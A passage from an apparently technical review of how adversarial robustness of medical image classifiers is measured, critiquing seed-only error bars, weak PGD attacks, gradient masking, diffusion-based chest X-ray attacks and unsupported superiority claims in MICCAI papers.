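The variation across the five seeds also doesn't capture differences between studies. In *ZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) had tested the same networks on clean images in February, with the same stated protocol and seeds. ZACH-ViT scored 0.707 ± 0.017 on PneumoniaMNIST in February and 0.813 ± 0.012 in April. On BreastMNIST, ABMIL rose from 0.526 to 0.706, moving from last of the four networks to first. Something other than the seed must have changed, perhaps the software or image preparation.

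### Non-robust features

The networks in the April study had ordinary training and lost most of their accuracy under attack, possibly because they relied on patterns that an attacker can easily change. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested how much of a medical classifier's accuracy can come from such patterns.

They call any measurable pattern that correlates with a class a useful feature. A useful feature is robust if it still indicates the right class after the worst perturbation within the budget, and non-robust if that perturbation makes it indicate another class. Non-robust features look like noise to people. The outline of a kidney is presumably robust, since changing each pixel by four grey levels does not hide it.

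To isolate the non-robust features, Mouton and colleagues followed a procedure from research on everyday photographs:

1. Train a network on the original training images.
2. For each training image that the network classifies correctly, pick a target class at random.
3. Attack the image with 100 steps of PGD, within a budget of 4/255, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Give the altered image the target class as its new label.
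5. Train a second network on the altered images only, and test it on the original test images with their true labels.

The new training set would look to a radiologist like the old one with random labels. The outline of a kidney no longer predicts the label, and only the faint patterns that the attack inserted do. If the second network does better than chance on unaltered test images, it must have learned from those patterns.

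It did so on all five MedMNIST sets. The second network reached a balanced accuracy of 59.2% on PathMNIST, where guessing among nine classes gives 11%, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. The test sets have 7,180 and 624 images, so sampling error cannot explain either result.

For the opposite test, Mouton and colleagues trained networks to avoid non-robust features, using TRADES with ten steps of PGD at the same budget. They measured robustness with AutoAttack at 4/255. The margins in the table come from the class counts for the two binary datasets. For the others, the margins are approximate because the calculation treats balanced accuracy as a simple proportion.

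| Data set | Test images | Clean, after TRADES | Under AutoAttack, after TRADES | 95% margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (bowel tissue) | 7,180 | 76.08% | 57.45% | ±1.1 points |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-ray) | 624 | 83.68% | 73.85% | ±3.6 points |
| OCTMNIST (retinal scans) | 1,000 | 72.60% | 59.00% | ±3.0 points |
| OrganSMNIST (CT slices) | 8,829 | 73.71% | 67.88% | ±1.0 points |
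| BreastMNIST (breast ultrasound) | 156 | 74.75% | 64.79% | ±8 points |

The networks trained only on non-robust features scored 0% under AutoAttack, as did the networks with ordinary training, except for one that classified a single BreastMNIST image correctly. Adversarial training evidently makes a very large difference on all five sets, including the smallest.

The margin for OrganSMNIST is much too narrow because its slices come from only 70 scans. At worst, the correct margin would be ±11 points, the same as for 70 independent images.

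Avoiding non-robust features lowered accuracy on clean images, for example by 12 points on PathMNIST and 10 on OCTMNIST. Mouton and colleagues also tested the networks on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images, and the adversarially trained ones did better on every set except PneumoniaMNIST. On degraded retinal scans, balanced accuracy was 60.9% after adversarial training and 27.7% after ordinary training. They conclude that developers should choose according to where they expect to use the classifier.

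They used the validation images to compare between 12 and 32 combinations of settings per network, but report no repeated runs or confidence intervals. This omission hardly matters for the large differences, but a difference of a few points on BreastMNIST might have reversed with another seed.

### Probabilistic robustness

A hospital is more likely to encounter a blurred image than an attacker. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, therefore propose measuring how often a classifier is right under random changes. For an image x with correct label y, they define

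R(x, γ) = P( f(x + δ) = y )

Here f is the classifier, and δ is a random change no larger than γ. R is the image's probabilistic robustness, the share of such changes that leave the answer correct.

Worst-case robustness is 1 for an image if the classifier is right for every permitted change, and 0 if any permitted change fools it. If one in a million permitted changes fools the classifier, probabilistic robustness, R, is 0.999999, but the image still counts as a failure in the worst case because an attacker may well find that change. For the same set of changes, R is never lower than worst-case robustness. R also depends on how likely each change is, so its value means little without the distribution of changes.

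Random testing cannot replace an attack. If 1,000 random changes all leave the answer correct, the rule of three puts the chance that a random change causes a failure below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. An attacker might still find a failure by following the gradient.

In July, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao applied the measure to two networks on PathMNIST, using six kinds of natural change to the images. ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the clean images correctly, but its probabilistic robustness was 66.0% under defocus and 40.2% under motion blur. ResNet-50 scored 72.3% and 40.7%. With 7,180 test images, each figure has a margin of error of about ±1.1 points. The gap under defocus is therefore real for these two networks, but the half-point gap under motion blur is too small to rank them.

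Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao argue that higher clean accuracy does not necessarily bring higher probabilistic robustness, since ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but not consistently more robust. Some of the differences behind this argument are very small. Under changes in colour saturation, ResNet-18 led by 0.14 points, or about ten images.

### What five seeds leave out

The standard deviations in the April study measure how much the score varies between training runs. All five runs were tested on the same images, so the standard deviations don't include the variation that would come from choosing different test images. If the 42 malignant test images in BreastMNIST are unusually easy, all five runs will score too high, and adding more runs would not correct the error.

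To separate the two sources of error, let qᵢ be the probability that a new training run classifies image i correctly. Some images have a qᵢ near 1 and some near 0, and others go either way. If researchers average the accuracy of S runs over n independent test images, the variance of the result is about

τ²/S + v/n + w/(S·n)

- τ is the standard deviation of the runs' true accuracies, which an unlimited test set would reveal.
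- v is the variance of qᵢ from image to image. It reflects the mix of easy and hard images.
- w is the average of qᵢ(1−qᵢ), the part of each image's result that changes by chance from run to run.

If overall accuracy is p, then v + w = p(1−p), the variance of a single outcome. More runs shrink the first and third terms but not v/n, which only more test images can reduce. Similarly, in probabilistic robustness, testing more random changes per image makes each R more precise but doesn't increase the number of patients.

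ZACH-ViT's result on PneumoniaMNIST, 0.231 ± 0.011 over five training runs, shows that a small standard deviation can be misleading. Variation between the runs gives the mean a standard error of 0.5 points. The choice of the 624 test images could add a margin of up to about ±3.5 points, because the mix of easy and hard radiographs affects the score, and the ±0.011 does not include this uncertainty.

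The same standard deviation can also exaggerate how much the runs differ. On a fixed test set, the variance between runs is about τ² + w/n, so runs with the same true accuracy still get different scores. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reports training a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The runs' scores on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of their true accuracies was only 0.03 points. When Jordan split the test set in half, the runs in the top quarter on one half were just 0.02 points better than average on the other.

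For tasks with two classes, Jordan derived a simple estimate of the variance between runs that are equally good:

(error rate) / (2n)

For BreastMNIST's 156 test images and an error rate of 30%, this gives a standard deviation of 3.1 points. A researcher who trains several models and keeps the best seed may therefore be choosing one that scored well by chance.

The estimate assumes, for example, that of the images that 30% of runs call malignant, about 30% are malignant. Networks trained on 100 images may not meet this condition. In the April study, the standard deviations on clean BreastMNIST images ranged from 1.0 points for ZACH-ViT to 7.1 for ABMIL. Jordan also found much larger true differences between runs when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images. This may apply to PathMNIST, whose test set comes from another clinical centre.

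Five runs are too few to measure even training variation precisely. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. For ABMIL on PneumoniaMNIST under PGD, the measured standard deviation is 6.8 points, so the true one could be from about 4 to 20 points.

### Resampling both images and runs

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed a way to combine the two sources of error for language models, and it works equally well for images. It needs a table with a row for each test image and a column for each run, with a 1 where the run classified the attacked image correctly and a 0 elsewhere. For BreastMNIST with five runs, the steps are:

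1. Draw 42 of the malignant rows at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some occur several times and others not at all. Draw 114 of the other rows in the same way.
2. Draw five of the five columns, again with replacement.
3. Calculate the balanced accuracy from the drawn rows and columns.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

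In each resample, every drawn training run must be scored on the same drawn test images. If each run had its own draw of images, chance variation in the test set would partly average out across runs, which cannot happen in reality because all the runs share one test set. To compare two defences, researchers use the same images for both and record the difference in each resample.

Ignoring the variation between training runs or between test items can change the conclusion. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in a language model, using 25 training runs of each and a test on 60 occupations. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

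Mouton and colleagues' score of 64.79% on BreastMNIST can serve as a worked example. Only four combinations of correct answers produce it:

| Malignant images right, of 42 | Other images right, of 114 | Share of cancers found | 95% margin from test sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 107 | 36% | ±7.6 points |
| 22 | 88 | 52% | ±8.5 points |
| 29 | 69 | 69% | ±8.3 points |
| 36 | 50 | 86% | ±7.0 points |

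The same balanced accuracy could belong to a network that misses most cancers under attack or to one that finds six out of seven. Reporting the two counts would settle it. The margins come from the standard error of balanced accuracy, with s and c again the shares of malignant and other images classified correctly:

½ · √( s(1−s)/42 + c(1−c)/114 )

In the second row, the malignant images make up about a quarter of the test set but contribute almost four fifths of the variance.

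Assume that the second row is the right one, so that the standard error for a single run is 4.3 points and its square is 18.7. Training variation is unknown here, so the rest of the example uses invented values: true accuracies that vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a correlation of 0.5 between two runs' results on the same image. The test-sampling variance of 18.7 then splits into equal halves. One half, 9.35, stays however many runs there are, and the other half shrinks with more runs. With five runs, the total variance is

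9.35 + (9.35 + 3²)/5 = 13.0

Its square root is 3.6, which gives a margin of ±7.1 points.

| Runs | Test images | Margin from the spread of the runs alone | Margin from both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | Not available | ±10.3 points |
| 5 | 156 | ±3.8 points | ±7.1 points |
| 25 | 156 | ±1.7 points | ±6.2 points |
| 5 | 624 | ±3.0 points | ±4.2 points |

With 25 runs, a margin based only on the spread between them would be less than a third of the real one. Even unlimited runs would leave a margin of ±6.0 points. Going from one run to five is worthwhile, but after that a larger test set helps far more than more runs.

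Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero resampled both seeds and images in their October follow-up. They tested versions of ZACH-ViT that classify an image by its distance, in a curved space, from a typical point for each class. On OrganAMNIST, another set of CT slices, reducing the curvature raised the success rate of the long attack from 89.7% to 99.3%. The 95% interval for the increase is 5.5 to 14.0 points, so variation among the five seeds or the selected images is unlikely to explain it. On blood cells and skin images, the increases were below one point, and their intervals include zero. However, the OrganAMNIST test slices come from 70 scans, the same ones used for OrganSMNIST, so the OrganAMNIST interval is probably too narrow.

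Neither source of error includes the effect of the original division into training and test images, which MedMNIST fixes for all users. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) tested this effect in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, a study of software that finds flaws such as blur and pen marks on tissue slides. They scored the same method on many random divisions and found that the customary division, with 24 test slides, gave a result at the 7th percentile. Four of those slides held 70% of the marked area, so the test set was equivalent to about six equally weighted slides. One improvement remained after a second training run and resampling of the slides, but the differences between the method's variants, and between the method and an older competitor, did not.

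## A chest X-ray evaluation with 5,120 images per dataset: errors that size does not cure

Larger test sets reduce sampling error, which comes from the choice of test images, but not systematic error, which shifts results in the same direction regardless of sample size. For example, an attack that is too weak inflates measured robust accuracy as much on 20,000 images as on 200. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, tested classifiers on 5,120 images from each of three collections. Sampling error is small at that size, so other errors are easier to see.

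### Sixteen studies, each with a single dataset

Dong and colleagues complain that medical defences are hard to compare because researchers test them in such different ways. Ghamizi and colleagues examined those ways for chest radiographs, in 16 peer-reviewed studies of attacks published from 2018 to 2021:

- All 16 used a single chest X-ray dataset.
- Nine used only two labels, such as normal and pneumonia.
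- Nine attacked a single network architecture.
- Only five considered an attacker without full access to the model.
- Two tested strong defences, and five tested defences that were weak or already broken.
- Fourteen used potentially strong attacks such as PGD, but with few steps and small budgets.

More test images would not have fixed any of these problems. Ghamizi and colleagues object especially to two-label tests, because one radiograph often shows several diseases and radiologists disagree about which. They argue that such tests make classifiers look too robust, since a classifier with many labels is easier to attack. They also dispute the early reports that attacks almost always succeed. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because if more labels make an attack easier, attacks should succeed even more often in a test with 18 labels.

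### Accuracy when an image has several labels

The experiment used six DenseNet-121 networks, each trained on a different set of radiographs: ChestX-ray14 from the NIH, CheXpert, PadChest (160,000 images), MIMIC, RSNA, and a combination of the first three. A seventh network, a ResNet-50, was also trained on the combination. Every network outputs a probability for each of 18 findings.

To score such outputs, Ghamizi and colleagues define k-accuracy. For an image with true labels y and predicted probabilities ŷ, it is

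acc_k = | top_k(y) ∩ top_k(ŷ) | / k

Here top_k picks the k labels with the highest values, so acc_k is the share of the k most probable true labels that are also among the network's k most probable predictions. The k-robust accuracy is the mean of acc_k over the attacked images. For k = 1, an image counts as correct if the network's highest-scoring label is also the most probable true label. Random guessing among 18 labels would score 5.6% for k = 1 and 16.7% for k = 3.

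The definition is incomplete for k = 3. If a radiograph shows one disease, the other 17 true labels are all zero, and nothing determines which two of them complete the top three. Averages of thirds over 3,200 images would be multiples of 1/9,600, but every published k = 3 result matches a whole number of images out of 3,200. Ghamizi and colleagues therefore probably used a simpler calculation, counting whether one true label was among the top three predictions.

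The same arithmetic casts doubt on the number of test images. A robust accuracy of 13.78% would mean that 705.5 of 5,120 images were classified correctly, which is impossible, but it matches 441 of 3,200. All the k = 1 results also fit a total of 3,200 images.

### A different winner for each test set and measure

The table gives k-robust accuracy under white-box PGD with 25 steps and a budget of 1/255.

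| Training images | NIH, k = 1 | NIH, k = 3 | CheXpert, k = 1 | CheXpert, k = 3 | PadChest, k = 1 | PadChest, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.78% | 21.41% | 34.38% | 43.03% | 3.31% | 13.88% |
| CheXpert | 1.62% | 6.28% | 0.88% | 9.03% | 1.31% | 19.47% |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 34.94% | 11.78% | 22.66% | 12.06% | 53.59% |
| MIMIC | 8.16% | 27.94% | 5.72% | 40.84% | 17.47% | 49.25% |
| RSNA | 8.09% | 21.16% | 5.38% | 17.00% | 7.22% | 16.38% |
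| Combined | 4.78% | 32.12% | 5.56% | 19.09% | 8.62% | 37.69% |

For k = 1, the NIH-trained network is the most robust on NIH and CheXpert images, and the MIMIC-trained network is the most robust on PadChest images. For k = 3, the PadChest-trained network is the most robust on NIH images too.

Sampling error cannot explain these shifts. The margin of error around 13.78% is ±0.9 points with 5,120 images and ±1.2 points with 3,200, but the NIH-trained network's accuracy differs by 31 points between CheXpert and PadChest. A study that used only one of these test sets could have reported a narrow confidence interval that gave almost no information about accuracy on the other two.

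However, the shifts may have little to do with robustness. If a network ranked the same finding first for every image, its score would equal the share of images with that finding, and no attack could lower that score. Diseases are not equally common in the three collections, so a network's k-robust accuracy can change tenfold between them even if an attacker can fool it just as easily in each.

Architecture has no consistent effect either. Of the two networks trained on the combined images, DenseNet-121 did better than ResNet-50 on CheXpert for k = 1 (5.6% against 2.6%) but worse for k = 3 (19% against 31%).

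Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that mixing datasets makes a network less robust. On NIH images, the combined network has the second-lowest white-box accuracy for k = 1, but the second-highest for k = 3 and the highest accuracy under transfer attacks.

### Measuring the risk of a wrong diagnosis

Confusing two diseases that often occur together may do less harm than confusing two that rarely do. To include this, Ghamizi and colleagues counted how often each pair of findings occurs together in the NIH collection. In that collection, infiltration and atelectasis are often found together, while infiltration and pneumothorax seldom are. They inverted the counts to get a matrix C, with high values for rare pairs. The attack and the measure work as follows:

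1. Find the label y* that the network considers most probable for the clean image.
2. Take the row C(y*), which is high for findings that rarely accompany y*.
3. Run PGD to move the network's output towards C(y*).
4. Multiply each predicted probability for the attacked image x* by the matching entry of C(y*), and add up the products.

In symbols, with M(x*) for the predicted probabilities,

RISK = M(x*) · C(y*)

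A high value means the attacked network predicts findings that rarely occur with its original prediction. The next table compares the six networks on NIH images under this attack, with binary cross-entropy as the loss.

| Training images | k = 1 | k = 3 | AUC | Mean squared error (lower is better) | RISK (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 2.69% | 12.43% | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| CheXpert | 1.19% | 8.19% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
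| PadChest | 0.19% | 16.50% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| MIMIC | 0.69% | 1.75% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| RSNA | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Combined | 3.00% | 11.12% | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

Four of the six networks come first on at least one of the five measures. The RSNA-trained network has by far the lowest squared error, yet it never ranks the true finding among its top three. Its AUC of 0.50 and tiny error are both consistent with outputs that hardly vary, which would make it another useless classifier that scores well because it is stable.

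RISK also has problems. It measures distance from the network's first answer, even when that answer is a wrong diagnosis. It also falls when a network gives every finding a low probability. A rare combination is not necessarily a dangerous mistake, and a missed pneumothorax can be an emergency whatever the network reports instead.

### Signs that the attack was too weak

Three of the study's own results suggest that the untargeted attack behind the 13.78% was not close to the worst case.

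Robust accuracy rose with the attack budget. For k = 1, it went from 3.84% at half a grey level to 8.06% at four grey levels. Any change allowed by a smaller budget is also allowed by a larger one, so accuracy under the best possible attack cannot rise as the budget grows. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too few for the larger budget. They report results for different numbers of steps only at the smallest budget, where 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps gave about the same result.

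Transfer attacks also reduced the combined network's accuracy on NIH images more than the white-box attack did, to between 2.25% and 2.53% compared with 4.78%. An attacker with full access can always compute the perturbation on another model, so full access should never be a disadvantage. The white-box attack left at least 72 more of the 3,200 images correctly classified. Even if no image was correctly classified under both attacks, McNemar's test gives z = 4.7, so the difference is not due to chance.

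The NIH-trained network's accuracy was 13.78% under the other attack but 2.69% under the risk-based attack, even though the risk-based attack had the harder task of producing a particular wrong answer. If both attacks had the same budget, the 13.78% figure overstated the network's robustness by at least 11 points. For k = 1, no network kept more than 2.7% accuracy under whichever of the three loss functions lowered its accuracy most. Ghamizi and colleagues wrote that reports of 100% success are "far from true", but their own stronger attack came close to 100%.

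For k = 3, the combined network's accuracy fell as expected, from 34.56% to 13% as the budget grew, and was also lower under white-box attack than under transfer, as expected. Ghamizi and colleagues do not say which network the budget results are for, but the results fit this one. The odd behaviour for k = 1 may therefore come partly from the measure. The k-accuracy on clean images would help to settle this, but they report only that every network has an average AUC above 0.79.

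Transfer attacks computed on five different networks left the NIH-trained network's accuracy between 15.66% and 15.81%, a range of five images out of 3,200. If these attacks had lowered accuracy much, the drop would surely have depended on which network they were computed on. They probably changed very little, so the NIH-trained network's clean accuracy for k = 1 may have been only about 16%, and the combined network's only about 2.5%.

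K-accuracy can be this low despite a good AUC because AUC measures how well a network ranks images for a single finding, while k-accuracy depends on how it ranks the findings within one image. If a network adds the same large amount to its score for infiltration on every radiograph, no AUC changes, but infiltration always ranks first. A combined network that starts at 2.5%, below the 5.6% of random guessing, could gain accuracy just because an attack shuffles its answers.

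The effect of a systematic error on a measured accuracy is easy to write down. If an attack leaves robust accuracy b too high, the typical error of the measurement is

√( b² + p(1−p)/n )

With b = 11 points and p = 13.78%, the typical error is 11.5 points on 100 images and 11.0 points on 5,120. The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so on 5,120 images it is narrow but centered about 11 points from the true value.

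### General checks for weak attacks

An attack can fail because the classifier is robust or because the attack cannot find the perturbations that would fool it. Some defences make the gradient that PGD follows useless, an effect called gradient masking. For instance, a layer that rounds pixels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and found that seven depended on this effect. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

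They list five signs of the problem:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not increase success.

Each of these contradicts something that must be true of the strongest attack, so detecting it doesn't require a large test set. A few hundred images are often enough.

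*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a general guide with a similar title to the chest X-ray study, also recommends reporting clean accuracy, confirming that doubling the number of steps does not help the attack, and stating all attack settings. It recommends counting an image as robust only if it is classified correctly under every attack. If PGD and another attack each leave 40% of the images correctly classified, the combined figure could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, depending on how many images are classified correctly under both. The guide warns against following its list mechanically, since a worthless defence might pass every item.

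AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), puts several of these checks into a fixed procedure. It combines two versions of PGD that need no manual settings with two quite different attacks. One of these, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Standard procedures can still miss a defence's particular weakness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) studied thirteen published defences, including their source code, and designed attacks for each.

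### Higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD

*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat, 2026) presents Robust-MAIL, an adversarially trained network that replaces some of its filters with random ones and adds random noise to its attention weights. The table gives its accuracy under three attacks.

| Images | Test images | PGD | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
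|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin (HAM10000) | About 1,000 | 65.6% | 78.6% | 80.7% |
| Chest radiographs, tuberculosis | About 420 | 90.5% | 92.3% | 91.4% |
| Mammograms | About 1,020 | 54.3% | 70.5% | 66.4% |
| Bowel tissue (PathMNIST) | 7,180 | 45.7% | 58.3% | 54.2% |
| CT slices (OrganAMNIST) | 17,778 | 44.2% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| Blood cells | 2,586 | 84.4% | 87.5% | 87.8% |

Accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than under PGD on all six sets. The same is true of the six competing defences that Dhar and colleagues tested, so the pattern holds in all 42 comparisons. AutoAttack contains improved versions of PGD, so it should normally reduce accuracy more.

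Accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than under PGD because Dhar and colleagues gave the two attacks different access. PGD had full access to the network, but AutoAttack computed its perturbations on a surrogate, a ResNet-101. This makes AutoAttack a transfer attack rather than the standard test, so the higher accuracy is not a sign of gradient masking. The surrogate also explains why accuracy under AutoAttack exceeds accuracy under Square Attack on three datasets, although AutoAttack includes Square Attack. The perturbation that is the worst of four for the surrogate need not be the worst for Robust-MAIL.

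This affects the main claim of Dhar and colleagues, who report gains of up to 9.34% over the best competing defence. The only lead of about that size is on skin images under AutoAttack. Under PGD, the lead on skin images is 4.8 points.

The PGD results have problems too. The stated step size, 10/255, is larger than the budget, 4/255. Unless this is a misprint, every step pushes each pixel past the limit, and the attack then pulls it back to four levels above or below its original value. The attack can never leave a pixel at a value between these two, so additional steps help much less than they should. Dhar and colleagues also used two other white-box attacks, but both are closely related to PGD.

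The randomness is a bigger concern. The attacker computes the perturbation with one set of random values, and the network then draws new ones before it classifies the image. Dhar and colleagues present this as part of the defence. An attacker who knows about it can average the gradient over many random draws at each step to find a perturbation that works for most of them. Athalye and colleagues used a similar method to attack randomised defences. Dhar and colleagues do not describe any such averaging.

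Some of their checks are reassuring. PGD reduced the network without the random components to 0% on skin images and 2.58% on tuberculosis radiographs, so the attack works on an undefended target. They also tried up to 100 steps and budgets up to 0.1, and Robust-MAIL still outperformed its competitors. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that defences based on random noise can pass the five-sign test even when their apparent robustness comes from masked gradients.

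On the tuberculosis radiographs, Robust-MAIL leads the best competitor under PGD by 4.3 points, or about 18 images, which equals the margin of error of ±4.3 points if errors are independent. On PathMNIST, which has a larger test set, its lead of 2.3 points exceeds the margin of ±1.6, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. The comparison still depends on an attack that may work better against one randomised defence than another.

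### Success rates that include earlier mistakes

Attack success rate is also unreliable without clean accuracy. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* covers seven networks, seven attacks, four medical datasets and five budgets, in 3,500 combinations. For each combination, it records the success rate and three measures of how much the attack changed the image: the overall size of the change, the level of noise, and the loss of visible structure.

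The measures of change correlated strongly with each other (at least 0.87 in magnitude) but almost not at all with attack success (between −0.11 and 0.03). When the perturbation budget grew sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, average success in transfer attacks between CNNs rose only from about 75.5% to 79%. The study concludes that success rate alone is an inadequate measure and recommends reporting several together.

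Reporting an attack's visibility makes sense because a doctor may notice a change of 32 grey levels. But a success rate that barely changes with the budget is one of the five warning signs. It may be harmless for white-box attacks on vision transformers, where success was already above 99%. It is harder to dismiss where success was 75% to 79% and had plenty of room to rise.

The likely cause is that the networks came from ImageNet and received no training on medical images. Such a network needs a new final layer to distinguish nine kinds of tissue, and an untrained layer gives more or less arbitrary answers. The study counts every misclassified image as a success and reports no clean accuracy. If a network misclassifies a share e of the clean images, and the attack fools a share a of the rest, the success rate is

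e + (1 − e)·a

Guessing among nine equally common classes gives e = 89%. An attack that does nothing would have a success rate of 89%, and one that fools the network on half of the images it had classified correctly would reach only 94%. This would also explain the weak correlations. The study's high transfer rates between networks are therefore also doubtful. Testing 3,500 combinations does not help, because they all have the same problem.

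### Attacks that generate a plausible radiograph

A budget of 4/255 covers only changes of up to four grey levels per pixel. Scanner settings and the patient's position can change thousands of pixels by much more without altering the diagnosis. A classifier may therefore resist every change within the budget and still fail on such an image.

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, search for failures among images that a generator considers realistic. They use Stable Diffusion, a model that produces pictures from text:

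1. Encode the radiograph in the generator's compressed format and add noise to it.
2. Have the generator remove the noise, guided by a prompt of the form "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is an adjustable placeholder.
3. Give the resulting image to the classifier and compute how far its answer is from the wrong answer that the attacker wants.
4. Adjust the part of the model that interprets the text, and repeat. The generator and the classifier stay fixed.
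5. Among the images that fool the classifier, keep the one closest to the original.

The table gives AUC on clean images and under three of the attacks.

| Task and network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Text-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.453 | 0.389 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.403 |
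| Several diseases, DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.523 | 0.564 | 0.488 |
| Several diseases, ResNet | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.453 |
| Several diseases, EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.444 |

Pal and colleagues conclude that their attack does the most damage, but the comparison is doubtful because single-step FGSM beat PGD in three of the six rows. On atelectasis, PGD lowered the ResNet's AUC by only 0.01, whereas the PGD attacks of 2018 reduced the accuracy of chest X-ray classifiers to zero. Pal and colleagues do not state the budgets, and a properly tuned PGD attack might well have done more damage than theirs.

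The generated images can be a threat even if they do not come out ahead in that comparison. They are a threat if the classifier's answer changes while the correct diagnosis stays the same, which image-similarity scores cannot establish. Pal and colleagues therefore asked a clinician, whose interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but only 73.8% of the images in the task with several diseases. In the remaining 26% of those images, the generator may have changed the visible signs of disease, so the classifier's new answer may have been correct.

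They do not give the number of images behind these percentages. The smallest sample that produces 95.9% is 49 images, with 47 interpretations unchanged, and its Wilson interval runs from 86% to 99%. A larger sample would narrow that range, but one reader's judgement would still decide every case. Radiologists sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings, so some of the interpretations might have changed even if the images had not been altered. Having several radiologists read both versions of each image, without knowing which is which, would separate the generator's effect from this variation.

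## Audits of superiority claims and confidence intervals in medical imaging

Small leads on small test sets are common throughout medical imaging, not only in research on adversarial attacks. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) found that only one of 221 segmentation papers from a leading 2023 conference gave a confidence interval. They estimated that the typical interval would be 0.03 wide, three times the typical lead over the second-best method. A year later, much the same group extended the audit to classification and asked how many claims of superiority might be false.

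### 347 conference papers

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined the 347 classification and segmentation papers from the 2023 conference on Medical Image Computing and Computer-Assisted Intervention (MICCAI), which accepted 730 of more than 2,300 submissions. Over 80% of the 347 claimed to beat earlier methods, usually with the best result in bold, but few tested whether chance could explain the lead.

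| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 126 | 221 |
| Papers with a significance test | 13% | 10% |
| Median test set, where there was one | 500 images | 62 images |
| Median lead of the best method over the second | 0.01 (accuracy) | 0.01 (Dice overlap) |
| Papers in the false-claim calculation | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
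| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |

Among the classification papers, the median claimed lead was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images. A one-point lead on 500 images is a difference of five images. The middle half of the papers used test sets of between 98 and 4,970 images.

More than half of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. Many of the others gave a standard deviation, but no classification paper calculated it on an independent test set. Some calculated it across cross-validation folds or training runs, which does not show how much the results would vary with a different sample of test images. The five seeds in the MedMNIST studies have the same limitation.

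Segmentation papers did better than classification papers, although their test sets were about an eighth of the size. Christodoulou and colleagues explain that a Dice score summarises thousands of pixels, so it carries more information per image than a single "right" or "wrong" classification. They still estimate that supporting a lead of 0.01 in Dice requires a test set ten times the median size for segmentation.

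### Calculating the probability of a false claim

The audit defines a false claim as one where the second-ranked method is actually at least as good as the first. The probability of a false claim depends on how often the two methods disagree, as does the result of McNemar's test, but papers almost never report how often they disagree. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore had to assume a value for congruence, their term for the share of test images that both methods classify correctly. They ran five network architectures on 12 medical classification tasks and found a median congruence of 0.67 (interquartile range 0.47 to 0.83).

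Suppose a paper reports accuracies of 75% for method A and 74% for method B on 500 images. With a congruence of 0.67, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Work out the four counts. Both methods are right on 335 images. A is right on 375 in all, so it alone is right on 40. B is right on 370, so it alone is right on 35. Both are wrong on the other 90.
2. Before using these counts, treat every way of dividing the whole population of images among the four groups as equally likely.
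3. Update this starting assumption with the counts. The result is a probability distribution for p₁, the true share of images that only A gets right, and p₂, the true share that only B gets right.
4. Draw many pairs of p₁ and p₂ from that distribution. The share of draws in which p₁ is no larger than p₂ is the probability of a false claim.

With x₁ and x₂ for the counts of 40 and 35, and n for the number of test images, the distribution in step 3 is a Dirichlet distribution, the standard one for shares that add up to 1:

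(p₁, p₂, 1 − p₁ − p₂) ~ Dirichlet( x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1, n − x₁ − x₂ + 2 )

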